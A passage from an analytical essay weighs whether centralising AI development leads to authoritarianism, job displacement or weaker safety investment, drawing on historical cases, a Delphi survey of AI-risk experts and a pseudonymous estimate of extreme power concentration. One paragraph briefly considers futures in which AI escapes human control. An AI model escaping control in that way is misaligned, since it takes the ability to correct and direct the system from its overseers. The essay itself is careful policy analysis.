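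The delay is consistent with the view that centralisation slows displacement, but monopoly was only one possible cause. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who studied the change in detail, stress how much else depended on the operators. AT&T had to replace equipment, renumber telephones and teach customers to dial. A company of the same size with competitors would have faced many of the same obstacles.

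AT&T automated its telephone exchanges in different cities in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare women in cities that had changed over with women in cities that had not. Automation eliminated most operators' jobs in a city. Ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or to have left the workforce. Young women who came of age after the change were no less likely to be employed overall, because they found jobs as secretaries and typists or in restaurants and other services.

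Recent payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues show nearly the reverse pattern. So far, young workers in jobs exposed to AI have suffered and older ones have not. One reason may be that AT&T closed a whole occupation in each city at once, while today's employers have mostly reduced hiring.

Later cohorts did better partly because automatic exchanges could connect calls but could not do the clerical work that employed women who would once have become operators. AI can already do much of that work. AT&T also automated the jobs of its own staff, so the case does not show how a monopolist would price AI for other employers. It does show that a monopolist can automate slowly and still eventually replace nearly everyone doing a job.

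### The danger of choosing cases that fit

With this much history available, a writer can find a precedent for almost any claim. If there are ten possible analogies, each as likely to support a claim as to contradict it, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least three will support it by luck. An essay that described only those three would look well researched. A critic of centralisation can cite Mayak and Iceland's banks, and a supporter can cite Rickover's navy and Canada's banks.

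Relying on famous cases makes the problem worse, because disasters lead to inquiries, books and films, while a monopoly that avoids accidents for 50 years attracts little attention. A list of well-known cases will therefore contain too many failures, both by single projects and by competitors. A fairer method is to state in advance which features a case must share with AI and then include every case that has them. Researchers can also learn more from comparing two cases that differ in one main respect, such as the navy's reactors and the weapons plants, than from a single vivid story.

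Even a well-chosen case may no longer apply. Andersen and Ross warn that studies of democracy usually assume its causes stay the same over time, although the effect of oil changed sharply within about two decades. If a change in who received the profits could alter the politics of oil that much, machines that can replace soldiers, officials and clerks might overturn other historical patterns too. The table compares the evidence from each case with the usual claims about AI.

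| Case | Arrow | Direction of the evidence | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil income | Displacement → authoritarianism | Moderate support after about 1980, but disputed | Oil states still need soldiers and officials |
| Irrigation | Centralisation → authoritarianism | Support, over many generations | Worked through land ownership, and nobody can copy a river |
| Mass armies | Displacement → authoritarianism | Mixed: some conscripts won the vote, and voters kept it when conscription ended | Governments still needed taxpayers and volunteers |
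| Nuclear weapons | Centralisation → authoritarianism | Mostly against | Useless for controlling a population |
| Atomic Energy Commission and weapons plants | Centralisation → lower safety investment | Support, mainly because the agency checked its own work | Civilian reactors had several competing builders |
| US Navy reactors | Centralisation → lower safety investment | Against | Crews shared the danger |
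| Soviet nuclear programme | Centralisation → lower safety investment | Support, confounded by dictatorship | Other countries can detect radiation |
| NASA's shuttles | Centralisation → lower safety investment | Some support: standards slipped without a domestic competitor | Failures were public and killed only the crew |
| Banks | Centralisation → lower safety investment | Close to no effect either way | Owners bear more of the loss, and governments can rescue banks |
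| AT&T's operators | Centralisation → displacement | Against on speed, but nearly all the jobs went in the end | The machines did one task, and clerical work was still available |

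## Expert surveys and probability estimates

No historical case resembles AI closely enough to settle the claims about centralisation, so some researchers ask specialists to weigh the arguments and give numerical estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 risks might do by September 2030. Three of the risks are relevant to the claims about centralisation: the centralisation of power, competition between developers, and inequality and unemployment.

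### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, asking experts the same questions in three rounds from September to November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers showed participants how everyone had answered, along with anonymous comments giving reasons, and let them revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

In a Delphi study, experts can notice when they have interpreted a question differently, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real. For example, one expert might take "power centralisation" to mean that a few companies become very rich, while another takes it to mean dictatorship. An ordinary poll would record only their first answers and average them, even though the two experts had answered different questions. Anonymity also makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. But the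 procedure adds no new evidence about AI, so later rounds don't correct for experts having all read the same few essays.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or authoritarian rule locked in worldwide. They did this for two scenarios: business as usual, in which companies and governments continue their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks, and pragmatic mitigations, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

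| Risk | Average severity, business as usual (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

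Inequality and unemployment were not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but the estimated chance that they would cause a catastrophe was still 11 per cent with pragmatic mitigations, higher than for competitive dynamics. One participant thought inequality would persist because automation would put some people out of work while enriching those who own the AI.

The intervals show how much the averages might vary if the researchers had surveyed a different set of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. The averages also hide much disagreement. An average of 18 per cent could come from a panel in which everyone said 18, or from one in which half said 2 and half said 34. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the likelihood of extreme outcomes, and disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including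 power centralisation.

### What the experts were judging

None of these figures is the probability that centralised AI development leads to authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues included harm in their definition of power centralisation, which was an AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Likewise, they defined competitive dynamics as an AI race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so an expert who doubted that racing makes developers careless could express that doubt only by giving a low rating.

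A catastrophe could also take many forms. A worldwide dictatorship would qualify, but so would a financial loss of just over $100 billion, which is less than half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital in the third quarter of 2026. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are hardly equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

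The panel gave high ratings to the dangers of both concentrated power and a race between rivals. Merging developers might reduce the danger of a race but increase the concentration of power, so the ratings don't show whether the experts would prefer developers to merge or stay separate.

More informatively, mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Power centralisation started higher and fell less, so Saeri and colleagues' point that risks that start higher have more room to fall can't explain the difference. If the experts were right, ordinary policy could do more about racing than about concentrated power. This would fit Hadshar and Davidson's view that governments could regulate the worst effects of domestic competition without merging companies. However, experts rated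 only the risks they claimed to know about, so the two figures come from partly different groups.

All the experts, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would have given each 12.5 per cent, so the experts chose power centralisation about twice as often as chance would produce. More than three-quarters of them still left it out of their top three.

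### Who answered

To take part, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues found them through a database, recommendations, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. They could track responses for the first two channels, through which 163 of the 826 people they invited took part.

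People who worry about AI risk are probably more willing to complete three rounds of questions about it. To take invented figures, suppose the 163 who accepted would put a risk at 18 per cent on average and the 663 others at 8 per cent. The average for everyone invited would then be 10 per cent, below the whole interval for power centralisation in the table. A narrow interval therefore can't correct for an unrepresentative panel. The sample was also 68 per cent male, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, so it contains little evidence of how specialists elsewhere see American or Chinese control of AI.

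Some participants had also contributed to other work on these questions. For example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised two of the scenario teams, and Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez were two of the three researchers who compared surveillance systems in six countries. With 272 participants, a few people can't have moved the averages much, but where the survey agrees with the scenarios, it doesn't provide fully independent support for them.

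Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters with a record of accurate predictions tend to give lower probabilities of extreme outcomes than specialists do. They cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated probability of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The comparison is weak evidence of which group is better calibrated, because a disaster that large would be far rarer than one that costs $100 billion.

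### A 23 per cent chance of rule by a few

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives a more specific estimate of about 23 per cent for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

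This would be a drastic change. Hadshar notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns even 1 per cent of it, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in most of the futures that make up this estimate. In one of the two largest routes, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's own leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. This share is lower mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government, as Davidson and colleagues also argued.

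Centralisation might have opposite effects on the two largest routes. A merger of American developers might keep an autocracy from overtaking them, but it would also leave a president with only one company to win over. Suppose a merger cuts the risk from the first route from 8 percentage points to 5 and raises the risk from the second from 7 to 11. The total would rise by one point, but slightly different guesses would make it fall. The 23 per cent figure can't show what a merger would do, because it is an average over worlds with different numbers of developers.

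The two assumptions also make the estimate easy to misread. If superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and researchers then have a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment, the chance of reaching this kind of concentration is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 10 per cent. If a single project were more careful and raised the chance of solving alignment to 80 per cent, the result would rise to about 13 per cent, even though nobody would be more likely to seize power once alignment was solved. The increase would come entirely from futures in which AI would otherwise have escaped human control. A fair comparison between one developer and several would also have to count the futures in which AI escapes control.

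The 23 per cent estimate concerns who controls the future and covers the rest of the century under two conditions. The Delphi panel's 18 per cent covers five years and includes harms that would leave most governments in place, so the first figure does not confirm the second.

### When a model is built on guesses

The ranges around the 23 per cent are wide, and nonplus describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can still help, because a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole argument. But small errors in the steps can compound. If a route needs a leader who tries to take power (30 per cent likely), AI that obeys (40 per cent) and opponents who fail to stop the attempt (50 per cent), it has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding. If each guess is 10 points too low, the true chance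 is 12 per cent, twice as high.

Simulations with feedback can be even more sensitive. Imagine one in which AI companies start with 20 per cent of economic power and their share grows by 15 per cent a year. After four years, when they hold 35 per cent, the government passes a law that would stop the growth if officials enforced it fully. The modeller then has to decide how much of the law's effect lobbying cancels.

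If lobbying cancels none of the law's effect, the companies' share stays at 35 per cent. If it cancels half, their share reaches 60 per cent after about 11.5 years, and if it cancels nine-tenths, after a little over eight. In this last case, passing the law two years earlier delays the 60 per cent mark by only about two months. A modeller who assumes that lobbying is very effective will therefore conclude that reform is nearly hopeless, and the precise dates will make this look like a finding rather than a result of the assumption.

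There are good reasons to question that assumption. Growing corporate power could provoke more opposition, and a politician might win votes by attacking the companies, which would make lobbying less effective over time. The companies might also lobby against one another, and American and Chinese companies would face different governments. The simulation leaves all of this out by treating the companies as a single group. It would produce the same result for one developer as for ten with the same combined share, so it models corporate power rather than centralisation.

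### What the numbers are good for

Some critics would keep estimates of this kind out of policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, argues that people trust a number more than a verbal judgement because most of the probabilities they meet come from a tested method. According to the essay, estimates of human extinction from AI have no such method behind them. It adds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine, which a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide. The authors don't object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises a long-running panel of AI experts.

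The objection also applies to the 23 per cent estimate, since nobody has observed any cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. It has less force against using such estimates to locate a disagreement. For example, the claim that a government could stop an ambitious company lowers the estimate for one set of routes. Readers who think governments are too slow can raise that estimate, and they can check the reasons given for the claim against evidence from real disputes between governments and AI companies.

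Forecasters could also begin with events that people can check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years, and the systems' record on these may show how far to trust the others, including the largest, which nobody could usefully wait to check.

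Forecasts about concentrated power are harder to score than forecasts about deaths or money. An 80,000 Hours interview about Hadshar's work describes an imagined future with free elections, won by whichever candidate offers the most generous handouts, in which a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Two careful observers might disagree about whether fewer than 25 people controlled that country. Forecasters could instead predict whether the United States will have only one frontier developer by 2035, and whether the V-Dem Institute will still class it as a democracy.

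A survey could come closer to the causal question by asking for the second forecast twice, first assuming that American developers merge and then assuming that they don't. Suppose experts gave a 15 per cent chance that the country would lose its democratic rating after a merger and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The difference still might not be their estimate of the merger's effect, because a president who forced companies to merge might already be more authoritarian than one who left them alone. The question would have to specify a merger with some unrelated cause, such as a collapse in investment that only one developer survived. Even then, the survey would measure only how strong experts believe the effect is, and their beliefs could be wrong.
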